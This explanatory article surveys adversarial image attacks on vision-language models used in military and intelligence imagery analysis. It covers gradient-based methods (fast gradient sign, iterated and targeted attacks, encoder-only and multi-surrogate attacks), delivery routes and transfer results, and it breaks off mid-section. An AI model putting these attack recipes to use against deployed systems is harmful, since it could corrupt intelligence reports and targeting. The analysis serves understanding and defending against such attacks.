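# Adversarial images and audio against multimodal models in defense and intelligence

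## Multimodal models in imagery and audio analysis, and what an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is an image, video or recording that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer about it. The alteration may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be a printed pattern in plain view. It differs from ordinary camouflage or a doctored photograph because the attacker optimizes it against a model. Researchers have studied such inputs since about 2013, mostly with programs that sort pictures into categories. Interest has since spread to multimodal models, which take images, video or audio as well as text and answer in text. Intelligence agencies have begun testing these models on material that an opponent has good reason to tamper with.

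### From sensor to decision

A satellite photographing an airfield records light as numbers, a few for each pixel. An infrared sensor records heat instead, and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines radio echoes received along a flight path into an image. Software on the ground then corrects the geometry, adjusts the contrast, compresses the data and cuts the scene into tiles small enough for a model. This processing changes pixel values, including those of anything an opponent has put into the scene, before the image reaches a model.

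Detection comes next. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyzes satellite imagery, explained that people label objects in existing images, a model learns from the labels, and running new imagery through the model yields detections. In Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting, a detection appears as a yellow box around an object in a satellite or drone feed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. There are far more images and detections than people could check by eye, so in practice software chooses most of what a person looks at. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of millions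 of detections a day, and the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

A vision-language model (VLM), a multimodal model that takes images and text as input, could work after the detector or alongside it. An analyst gives it the tile and a question, such as which aircraft are on the apron and what has changed since Tuesday, and it produces a few sentences. The analyst may or may not check those sentences against the image before writing a report.

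Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes six steps in the US targeting process: a commander asks for options; intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list; a "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions; a lawyer advises; planners turn the database into a war plan; and operations staff issue the orders. If the report described the airfield wrongly, the error would enter at the second step. After that, people work largely from the database and may never reopen the image. Defense One traces the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to a similar error, an outdated designation.

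Some products do not go through an analyst. Whitworth told a conference that NGA now labels certain reports "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and Breaking Defense quotes the explanation that "no human hands" take part in their template or dissemination.

Audio goes through similar steps. A microphone or radio receiver picks up a signal, software filters and compresses it, a model transcribes or translates the speech or identifies the speaker, and a linguist or analyst works from the output.

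### What is inside a vision-language model

Most earlier military work used narrow object detectors, the basis of modern automatic target recognition (software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data). A detector has a fixed list of classes, such as aircraft, truck and launcher, and cannot answer questions about anything else. For each image tile, it returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the display shows only the boxes that score above a threshold.

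A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called embeddings. A small connecting network converts the embeddings into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model uses the converted image and the user's question to produce an answer one word-piece at a time. For example, LLaVA-1.5, an open research model from 2023, shrinks each picture to 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and computes 1,024 numbers for each square.

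The probability that the model gives a particular answer $y$, made of pieces $y_1, \dots, y_n$, to question $q$ about image $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x, q) = p(y_1 \mid x, q)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, q, y_1)\cdots p(y_n \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Every factor depends on the pixels in $x$, and anyone with the model's weights can work backwards through the arithmetic to calculate how a slight change to any pixel would raise or lower the probability of any chosen sentence. These sensitivities, one for each color channel of each pixel, make up the gradient, which is the attacker's main tool.

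Developers often don't train the encoder from scratch. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on about 400 million captioned pictures, pulling the embeddings of each picture and its caption together and pushing mismatched pairs apart. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder unchanged, and many other open VLMs use CLIP or a close relative, so different products may share the component that an image attack targets. Audio models have an equivalent encoder, which usually starts from a spectrogram (a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time).

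Vision-language models (VLMs) are attractive because users can ask about a new kind of object without first collecting thousands of labeled examples. Their mistakes are harder to count than an object detector's, which are missing boxes, extra boxes or wrong labels. A VLM can name the right aircraft but get the number wrong, or list everything on the apron correctly and then add a false sentence about what the crews are doing. Its answer also depends on the question, so an image that misleads it on one question may not mislead it on another.

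### What the public record shows

Object detection is by far the best-documented use. In *Sensing the Threat*, NGA's former director for analysis writes that it was the core function of Project Maven when the Pentagon launched the program in 2017 to deal with drone video, and that analysts still do much of their scanning by hand (Pierson, 2026). NGA's current director told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that analysts use computer vision, including Maven's, to detect objects and triage imagery. In the same testimony, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, the director expects the agency's data to more than triple by fiscal 2032 and does not mention multimodal models (Bredenkamp, 2026).

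The use of language models for text is also fairly well documented. CSIS reports that Maven Smart System reaches them through a software layer made by Palantir, the system's main contractor. They answer questions in plain language and work on documents that users upload. According to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, whom CSIS cites by way of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, a language model can also take in thousands of detections from computer-vision models and find patterns across time. Anthropic's Claude has supplied these functions. Al-Monitor (2026) credits Claude with Maven's natural-language capability, and Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that Maven has used both computer vision and Claude in the war on Iran.

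Accounts differ on how much Claude does there. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a merger of Claude with Maven in late 2024, after which commanders could generate target lists using criteria they chose. Defense One calls Claude an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps synchronize other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Both may be describing the same thing. If an officer asks for every radar station in a province and Claude retrieves them from records that other software made, the combined system has produced a target list, but Claude has arguably recommended nothing. Defense One's version fits better with the detail in CSIS. It would also mean that if a misleading image fooled the detector, the language model would pass on the error with no way to detect it, because it works from detection records and never receives the pixels.

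There is little evidence of general-purpose models reading the imagery themselves. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reports in one line that the military has used Claude "to analyze satellite imagery or intelligence". Axios gives no source for this, and the "or" leaves unclear whether Claude analyzed imagery. Axios also could not confirm what Claude did in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The claim is plausible, since the commercial version of Claude accepts images.

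NGA's *BIG-ST BAA (HM0476-23-BAA-0001)* (2024), a call for research proposals, names GPT and CLIP as the foundation models that prompted it, and lists turning overhead imagery into a correctly labeled map among the abilities it seeks. Later that year, Breaking Defense's *‘AI gold mine’* (2024) reported that the agency had started training AI on its image archive together with analysts' reports on those images, and VLMs learn from such pairs of images and text. In the spring of 2025, DefenseScoop's *The year of ‘NGAI’* (2025) quoted Whitworth as saying that NGA had run three multimodal test cases, which were too early in their development to describe. In the May keynote, Whitworth mentioned "at least three multimodal tests" and said that multimodal foundation models were already improving the agency's speed and confidence. A year later, SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for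 always-on intelligence* still called such models a key area of development. It quoted the deputy director, Brett Markham, saying that NGA has "neither the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch, and so depends on commercial ones.

Sources use "multimodal" in different senses. Whitworth defined it as getting a model to translate what computer vision finds into text, which is close to a VLM. SpaceNews uses it for any pipeline that combines optical, radar, infrared and text data, which several separate models could do without a VLM. An official's remark that an agency uses multimodal AI is therefore weak evidence that a VLM is describing its satellite images.

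These sources document NGA testing models that generate text from imagery. None shows a VLM's interpretation of an image informing a strike. Much of this work is classified, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that none exists, and some analysts may well already use VLMs routinely to analyze images.

The choice of model is also unsettled, so an attacker who has tuned an image to one model may have to start again when the supplier changes. After Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk and President Trump ordered agencies to move off Claude within six months. A Marine Corps colonel confirmed to Janes in March that the service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed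 to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would be used in Maven.

### Terms for describing an attack

Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper for a NATO air-power center, defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. In symbols, the attacker starts from an ordinary image $x$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$, a change optimized to alter the model's output. In the most common laboratory setup no pixel may change by more than a perturbation budget, epsilon:

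$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel } i$$

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an epsilon of 16 allows each pixel value to change by about 6 percent of the range. An adversarial patch can instead change pixels by any amount, but only inside a confined area, and anyone can see it.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose, which is usually harder to achieve. In the airfield example, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model calls the fighters buses or boats, while a targeted attack might require it to say "the apron is empty." Success is simple to score for a detector, but a VLM can describe an airfield correctly in hundreds of ways, so researchers have to choose a test. They might require that the word "aircraft" disappear from the description,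 or that a second model judge the meaning to have changed. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass the study's own test, so rates from different studies are often not comparable.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can use them to compute its gradients. An attacker without the weights can build or download a surrogate model, make a misleading image against it, and hope the image also works on the target. If it does, the attack has transferred. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out in a RAND Corporation study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, that these cases are the ends of a range. A real opponent probably has partial knowledge, such as the model's general design or the source of its training data.

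Zhang and colleagues also separate two aims, hiding an object and inventing one, which affect reviewers differently. An attacker can force a false negative, where the detector draws no box around a real aircraft, or a false positive, such as a box on bare concrete. In their scenario people review only the positive detections, which seems realistic given the volumes, so a hidden aircraft never reaches a reviewer. Reviewers can reject an invented aircraft, though enough false detections will use up their time or teach them to ignore the system. A VLM could plausibly also describe an object but misidentify it, for example by calling a military truck civilian. A reviewer would still see a report about a truck, but would have less reason to check it.

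Adversarial inputs target a model that has already been trained. In The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence publication, Shaza Arif distinguishes these "evasion" attacks from poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, and from extraction, which uses repeated queries to obtain sensitive information.

### Three routes to the model

An attacker can change the object or scene with paint, a printed pattern or a reflective surface, and let the opponent's sensor collect the result. This requires no access to anyone's computers. However, the perturbation has to survive distance, weather, viewing angle and the processing described above, and the attacker cannot choose when the satellite passes.

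The second route is to change the signal. The attacker may shine light at a camera, send radio energy toward a radar, play sound near a microphone, or alter the data on its way from the sensor to the model. Arif lists communication links as possible targets, along with sensors and the places where data is stored and labeled. An attacker who tampers with data in transit can control exact pixel values, as most laboratory attacks assume. Zhang and colleagues set that case aside because an intruder who can rewrite sensor data inside a military network could also do more destructive things there. They assume physical delivery and conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies.

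Their reasoning does not cover the third route, the supplied file. Intelligence services collect photographs, videos and recordings that other people made. Defense One suggests that Maven's open-source inputs might include social media posts with hints about enemy forces, and CSIS describes a tool that runs a language model over documents users upload. Someone who posts a picture expecting an opponent to collect it controls every pixel when posting it, without breaking into any system. Websites and messaging apps usually recompress the file, which may weaken the perturbation. This route also suits VLMs better than the others do, because nobody has a dedicated detector for such a varied collection of images.

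All of these routes require gradients, so the attacker needs the weights of a suitable model. The easiest case is a defense system that runs an open-weight model, because the opponent can download the same file. This is plausible, since Batir told SpaceNews about working to integrate "some of the latest open-source large language models" while at Maven. If the deployed model is secret, a related open one may serve as a surrogate, especially if both use the same vision encoder. An insider at the developer, the contractor or the agency could also copy the weights, or a hacker could steal them. Zhang and colleagues tested a defense against theft in which the owner keeps spare models and swaps one in after a leak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so an outsider attacking those is mostly left with surrogates. Nobody outside a classified network can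 test images on the copy that runs there, but anyone with an account may well be able to test them on the commercial version of the same model.

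## How gradients are used to make a misleading image

Developers train a model by measuring how wrong its answers are and adjusting its weights to shrink the error. This measure of error is the loss. For a model that sorts pictures into classes, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$:

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Training software calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can use the same software to calculate the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J$, while keeping the weights fixed. A positive entry in this gradient means that raising that pixel value would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it would.

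### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that needs only one gradient calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. The budget limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another. The attack therefore moves every value by the full epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more.

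A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why such small changes can matter. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the attack shifts the model's score by $\varepsilon m n$. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose that the average absolute weight is only 0.001 and the budget is 8/255:

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7$$

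No pixel value has moved by more than about 3 percent of its range, which few people would notice. But if the model converts the score into the probability of an aircraft in the usual way, a shift of 4.7 is enough to lower that probability from 91 percent to 9 percent. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel. If all the weights are about equally large, the noise typically shifts the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less.

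Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate went from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. (The budget was a quarter of the pixel range, which is easy to see, though people can still read the digits.)

Deep networks are not linear, and how far the example carries over to them is disputed. Many consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined at their edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an ordinary image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, with more edges along the attack's direction than along a random one, and concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. It does refute the strict version, but the looser claim that thousands of tiny pushes in the right directions add up seems to hold, since the one-step attack works on deep networks. However, the gradient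 at the original image becomes a poor guide as the image moves away from it.

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recalculate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote the iterated attack as

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\}$$

Each round calculates the gradient at the current image $x_k$ and moves every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$. The clip operation then pulls back any value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original picture or left the range from 0 to 255. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the chosen wrong class $t$ in place of the correct one and reverses the sign, so that the loss for $t$ goes down:

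$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, t))\}$$

Most later attacks are variants of this loop, which is known as projected gradient descent. When a perturbation must still work when photographed, attackers average the gradient over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation.

On 50,000 photographs, the one-step attack halved the accuracy of a standard classifier even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets helped little until they were big enough to ruin the picture. Iterated attacks fooled the classifier more often with finer changes. In their later experiments, Kurakin and colleagues limited the budget to at most 16 steps out of 255, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. They also noted that untargeted attacks often cause uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed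 of sled dog for another. An opponent hiding a fighter jet would gain little if the model named a different fighter jet.

### Forcing a sentence out of a VLM

A VLM has no list of classes, so the attacker needs a loss for whole sentences. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, used the model's own probability for a sentence. To force a sentence with the word-pieces $t_1, \dots, t_n$ in answer to question $q$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

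$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{l=1}^{n} \log p(t_l \mid x + \delta, q, t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})$$

For an untargeted attack, the attacker uses a correct caption and maximizes the same sum. Either way, the attacker has to backpropagate the gradient through the whole model to the pixels.

Schlarmann and Hein tested this on OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with a CLIP encoder, using 100 everyday photographs and changing each pixel value by at most one step out of 255. They evaluated the untargeted attack with CIDEr, which measures how closely the model's captions match human ones. The model scored about 84 on unaltered pictures, while human captions shuffled at random among the pictures scored about 3. They counted the targeted attack as a success only if the output contained the exact target sentence.

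| Iterations | CIDEr under untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

After ten iterations, the caption score had fallen by more than half, but no targeted attack had succeeded. Longer sentences were harder to make the model produce. With 500 iterations at this budget, it produced "Please reset your password" 52 percent of the time and an eight-word false claim about vaccination 4 percent of the time. Quadrupling the budget raised these rates to 100 and 84 percent.

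Later studies of LLaVA-1.5 ran the attack for longer. *AdPO* (2025) reports 100 percent targeted success after 10,000 iterations at a budget of 4/255. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) got close to 100 percent in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, using 25 pictures with three target captions each. These samples are small, but the results are similar, and an attacker with LLaVA-1.5's weights and enough computing time can probably make it output most short sentences.

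LLaVA-1.5 is old and easy to attack, though. *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tested two open models working as shopping agents in a simulated online store. Two iterated gradient attacks succeeded 53 and 54 percent of the time against LLaVA-1.5, but only 7 and 8 percent against the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

One reason an attack can fail is the way the attacker calculates the loss. Each term in the sum assumes that the model has already produced the earlier words of the target sentence. When the model runs by itself, it has to choose the first word too, and if it starts with the true description, it may never produce the rest of the target. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, tried to make Qwen2.5-VL describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." at a budget of 16/255. The word "coconut" appeared in the output for 38 photographs.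 For nine more, the loss in the attack's first stage fell below the cutoff for success, but the model's own description never mentioned a coconut.

The paper also reports that after the word "A", "coconut" ranked 3,488th among 152,064 possible next pieces for every picture, altered or not, and calls this a constant of the architecture. This is hard to accept because the paper describes the loss as falling to near zero. The loss averages terms that are never negative, so it could only fall that far if "coconut" had become very probable. It seems more likely that the rank was measured without the picture.

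### Attacking only the encoder

Most of the cost of a whole-model attack comes from the language model, and an attacker can simply leave it out. In August 2026 three researchers at Thales, a French defense and electronics company, published an attack of this kind: Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. The attacker picks a second picture that shows what the VLM should report, runs it through the vision encoder $v$, and changes the first picture until its embedding is close to the second one's:

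$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \lVert v(x + \delta) - v(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert^2$$

The untargeted version pushes the embedding as far as possible from where it started, by maximizing $\lVert v(x + \delta) - v(x) \rVert^2$. (At the original picture this distance is zero and so is its gradient, so the attack starts from a copy with a trace of random noise.)

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) had already described targeted images made against CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, and then shown to several VLMs. The attacker also does not need a second picture as a target, because CLIP embeds captions as well as pictures. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) moves a picture's embedding toward that of a sentence, averaging over several CLIP surrogates.

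Attacking only the encoder takes less computation mostly because the encoder is small. In the four VLMs that Zini and colleagues attacked, it held between 1.6 and 18 percent of the parameters. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen has the same encoder as the small version, and there the share is only 0.9 percent, so a bigger language model does not increase the computation this attack needs. On the small Qwen model, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds per image on one high-end GPU, while an attack through the whole model ran for over 20 minutes without success. Zini and colleagues do not say how many images they used for this comparison.

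*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer numbers for untargeted attacks. It estimates that a strong attack on the whole model would take 42 hours for a full set of captioned photographs. Its encoder-only attack took 5 hours, which the paper describes as an eightfold reduction in time. Part of that reduction came from running the encoder-only attack for only 50 iterations. With 100 iterations it took 8.5 hours, still about five times faster than the whole-model attack.

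Encoder-only attacks also work under many prompts, because the encoder in a typical VLM processes the image without reference to the question. The language model receives the same corrupted embedding whether the analyst asks for a description, a count of aircraft or a comparison with an earlier image. Mei and colleagues prove that, for VLMs whose connecting network is a single matrix $W$, the change that reaches the language model is at least as large as the change in the encoder's output multiplied by the smallest singular value of $W$. If that value is above zero, the connecting network cannot cancel the perturbation. The proof covers only the size of the change, not its effect on what the model writes.

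A whole-model attack depends on the prompt it was made for. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations made to spoil captions did little harm when the model had to answer questions, and vice versa. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) addresses this with CroPA, which adjusts the prompts along with the image so that the perturbation still works when the wording changes. This takes more computation, and *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports over six hours of GPU time for 50 images.

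Still, the attacks degrade some tasks more than others. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the encoder-only attack in *VEAttack* cut caption scores by 94.5 percent on average, accuracy on questions about text in pictures by 75.7 percent, and accuracy on general questions by 45.2 percent. On general questions, the model attended more to the wording of the question. A model can also guess the answers to many of these questions without the picture.

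It is less clear how much the language model can resist the attack. Malik and colleagues conclude that the attack does its harm mainly through the encoder, even when the attacker has optimized through the whole model. Arokiaraj and colleagues place the decisive step later, in the language model. They tracked the rank of the word "coconut" inside the model and found that the attack had raised it by thousands of places at the point where the embedding enters the language model, whether or not the picture led the model to output "coconut". By the last layer, the word still ranked well above its position for the unaltered picture in cases where the model output "coconut", but it had fallen below that position in the other cases.

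These two findings are compatible because a corrupted embedding may be enough to spoil an answer, while the language model has more influence over whether the output contains one particular sentence. But the second result is a correlation from one model and one target word.

### What the Thales study measured

Zini and colleagues illustrate their attack with one altered photograph of a military tank, which Granite-Vision, an open VLM, describes as an ambulance. For the measurements, they drew 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures of objects and scenes, and paired each at random with another as its target. For example, the attack might have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. They ran 50 iterations against each of four open VLMs and repeated the experiment four times. The budgets are fractions of the pixel range, so 0.05 is about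 13 steps out of 255.

| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

Each VLM described the altered picture in one sentence. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, compared this sentence with a second description and returned true or false for whether the attack had succeeded. A targeted attack counted as a success if the model judged that the two descriptions shared the same main "idea, object, or action", and an untargeted attack did if it judged that they differed in one of these.

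This test is too lenient for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Because of the "or", a man running could pass for a dog running in the targeted test, and a change of emphasis could count as a change of meaning in the untargeted test. A natural control would be to add random noise of the same size and measure how often the judge still labels the descriptions different. Zini and colleagues don't report this control or any comparison of the judge with human raters. Phi's targeted rate stays near 2 percent whatever the budget, and might reflect only chance matches and judging errors.

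In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) show that an attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. They collected 6,615 pairs of answers from four open VLMs, with one answer in each pair responding to a clean picture and the other to an altered version of it. A mechanical text comparison found that the answers differed in 66.4 percent of pairs, while a language-model judge found a substantial change in 46.6 percent. Only 50 answers (0.756 percent) contained anything related to the attacker's chosen content, and two contained the exact phrase. These results probably understate what a dedicated targeted attack can do, because the method transfers the attacker's message from one image to another and loses part of it. Liu and Lao checked their judge only against a second language model.

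Kwak and colleagues' design is better in one respect. Their judge scores similarity from 0 to 1, and they count scores above 0.5 as successes. They also report the average score and the results for other cutoffs, so readers can see how much the cutoff matters.

The high untargeted success rates in the Thales study are probably roughly right. Even if the judge were wrong about one picture in five, most of the attacks would still have worked. *VEAttack* also supports this with a collapse in caption scores, which were measured without a judge. The gap between 93 and 99.8 percent is too small to rank the models by.

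The targeted rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Fifty iterations is few for a targeted attack. The paper names the iterated sign method, but its pseudocode has no sign step and multiplies the raw gradient by a step size. When the gradient is small, such an attack may never use up its budget, which might be why a larger budget made so little difference for three of the four models. A budget of 0.20 also lets a pixel value move by 51 out of 255, well beyond what Kurakin and colleagues considered slight noise.

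### Why a chosen error is harder to cause than any error

In all of these experiments, it is much easier to push a model into an unrelated answer than into a chosen one, and *Chain of Attack* (2024) reports the same gap for large VLMs.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones partly because of geometry. An untargeted attack can move the embedding in whichever direction the encoder is most sensitive to, because nearly every direction leads away from the correct description, while a targeted attack has to bring it close to a particular embedding. In LLaVA-1.5, the image has 338,688 pixel values and the embedding has 589,824 numbers, so the attacker has fewer values to adjust than numbers to match, and can change each value only slightly. An exact match is therefore generally impossible, and the attacker has to rely on an approximate one, which may not be enough.

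The probability of a target sentence is the product of the probabilities of its word-pieces. If the model gives each of ten word-pieces a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.35. An attacker who only wants to make a description wrong may need to change just one noun.

Untargeted attacks are easier, but the errors they produce are often absurd. In examples from Schlarmann and Hein, they made a model describe bananas as "A pug in an onion" and a zoo enclosure as "spider web" repeated over and over. A description like this of the airfield image would keep it out of a search for "aircraft", which may be all the opponent wants, but anyone who read it would know something had gone wrong. "The apron is empty" would raise no suspicion, but producing it takes a targeted attack.

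An opponent would rarely need a change as large as turning a dog into a lamp, however. Making a military truck pass for a civilian one is a much smaller change in meaning and may well be easier than the random pairs in the Thales study, though none of these experiments measured it. The category of object also seems to matter. In the coconut experiment, between half and two thirds of the pictures of trucks and trains were susceptible, while none of the pictures of birds or beds were. Each of these figures must be based on a small number of pictures, since there were only 38 successes in all.

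## Whether an attack made on one model works on another

Images made to mislead one image classifier have long worked on others. A large 2024 study found almost no transfer between VLMs, but attacks published in 2026 made commercial VLMs describe the wrong picture more than half the time. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the attackers had different goals.

### Why models share mistakes

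The simplest reason an attack on one model works on another is that the two share a component. If two VLMs use the same unmodified CLIP encoder, a perturbation that corrupts the encoder's output in one corrupts it identically in the other. Any difference in the attack's effect must then come from the connecting network or the language model.

Models with no part in common can still make the same mistakes, because developers train them on similar data for similar purposes. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show with a simple proof how far this goes. Take a model that turns an image $x$ into internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and then into a score:

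$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Two models may compute the same scores from different internal numbers. In the proof, the first model has internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and weights $w$, and the second has $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^T w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix that cancels out of the score. A perturbation of the pixels then does the same harm to both models, since they give the same score to every image. But a perturbation $d$ added to the internal numbers shifts the first model's score by $w \cdot d$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Qd)$, which can differ.

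If $Q$ is a random rotation of $H$ dimensions and $d$ is the most harmful choice for the first model, the effect on the second is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction for the attacker. LLaVA-1.5's encoder computes 1,024 numbers for each square of a picture, so $H$ is 1,024 and the effect is about 2.5 percent as large.

Real models fall between these extremes. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of a small classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel perturbations made using some of the copies worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the rest. Perturbations of the internal numbers worked on the attacked copies but rarely on the others.

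*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) used more than 40 open VLMs to look for images that would make a model comply with harmful requests. The images always worked on the VLM they were made to attack but almost never on a different one, even when the two had the same vision encoder or language model. Attacking eight VLMs at once produced an image that worked on all eight and on none outside the group. These attacks changed pixels, so by the argument above they should have transferred. Gupta and colleagues explain the failure by arguing that a VLM's real input is text, and that an image acts more like interference with the language model's internal numbers.

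That can't fully explain the results, since images in the 2026 studies do transfer. A plausible explanation is that a jailbreak has to push the language model into behavior that no ordinary picture causes, so the optimization finds embeddings specific to that model. An image that imitates a photograph of a bus only needs an embedding close to those of bus photographs in each encoder, and every VLM already describes such embeddings sensibly. Encoders trained on similar captioned pictures should associate largely the same visual features with a bus. However, none of these studies tested both kinds of attack on the same models, so this explanation is a guess that fits the results.

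### RAND's test of what the attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues measured in 2022 how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the target. They trained a small classifier with 73 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. They then attacked it with the one-step fast gradient sign method, generating the adversarial images using either the classifier itself or a substitute that the attacker had trained.

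| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The attacker with no inside knowledge did 85 percent as much damage as the attacker who had the model. Random guessing among ten classes is right 10 percent of the time, so even the weakest attack left the classifier not much better than chance. The difference between 15 and 16 percent is too small to show whether it matters more to keep the data or the architecture secret.

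The experiment also showed a drawback to keeping spare models to swap in after a leak. Splitting the training data three ways to build the spares makes each one weaker. Under attack, their scores fell to between 10 and 12 percent, while the model trained on all the data fell to 18 percent.

These numbers don't show how well an attack would work on a modern VLM, because the test used 32-by-32-pixel pictures and a three-layer network, and counted any wrong answer as a success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's substitute closely resembled the target because CIFAR-10 is so uniform. To check this, they heavily blurred the attacker's training pictures, which weakened the attack by only two percentage points, but blurred pictures of the same ten classes are still close to the originals. A real opponent would have to guess at a far larger model with far more varied training data.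 Zhang and colleagues present the test as a demonstration and recommend that the Pentagon repeat it on the models it uses.

### One perturbation for several surrogates

To avoid depending on the quirks of one surrogate, attackers use several at once. They look for a single perturbation that brings the altered picture close to a target picture in every surrogate encoder:

$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \omega_m \, D_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

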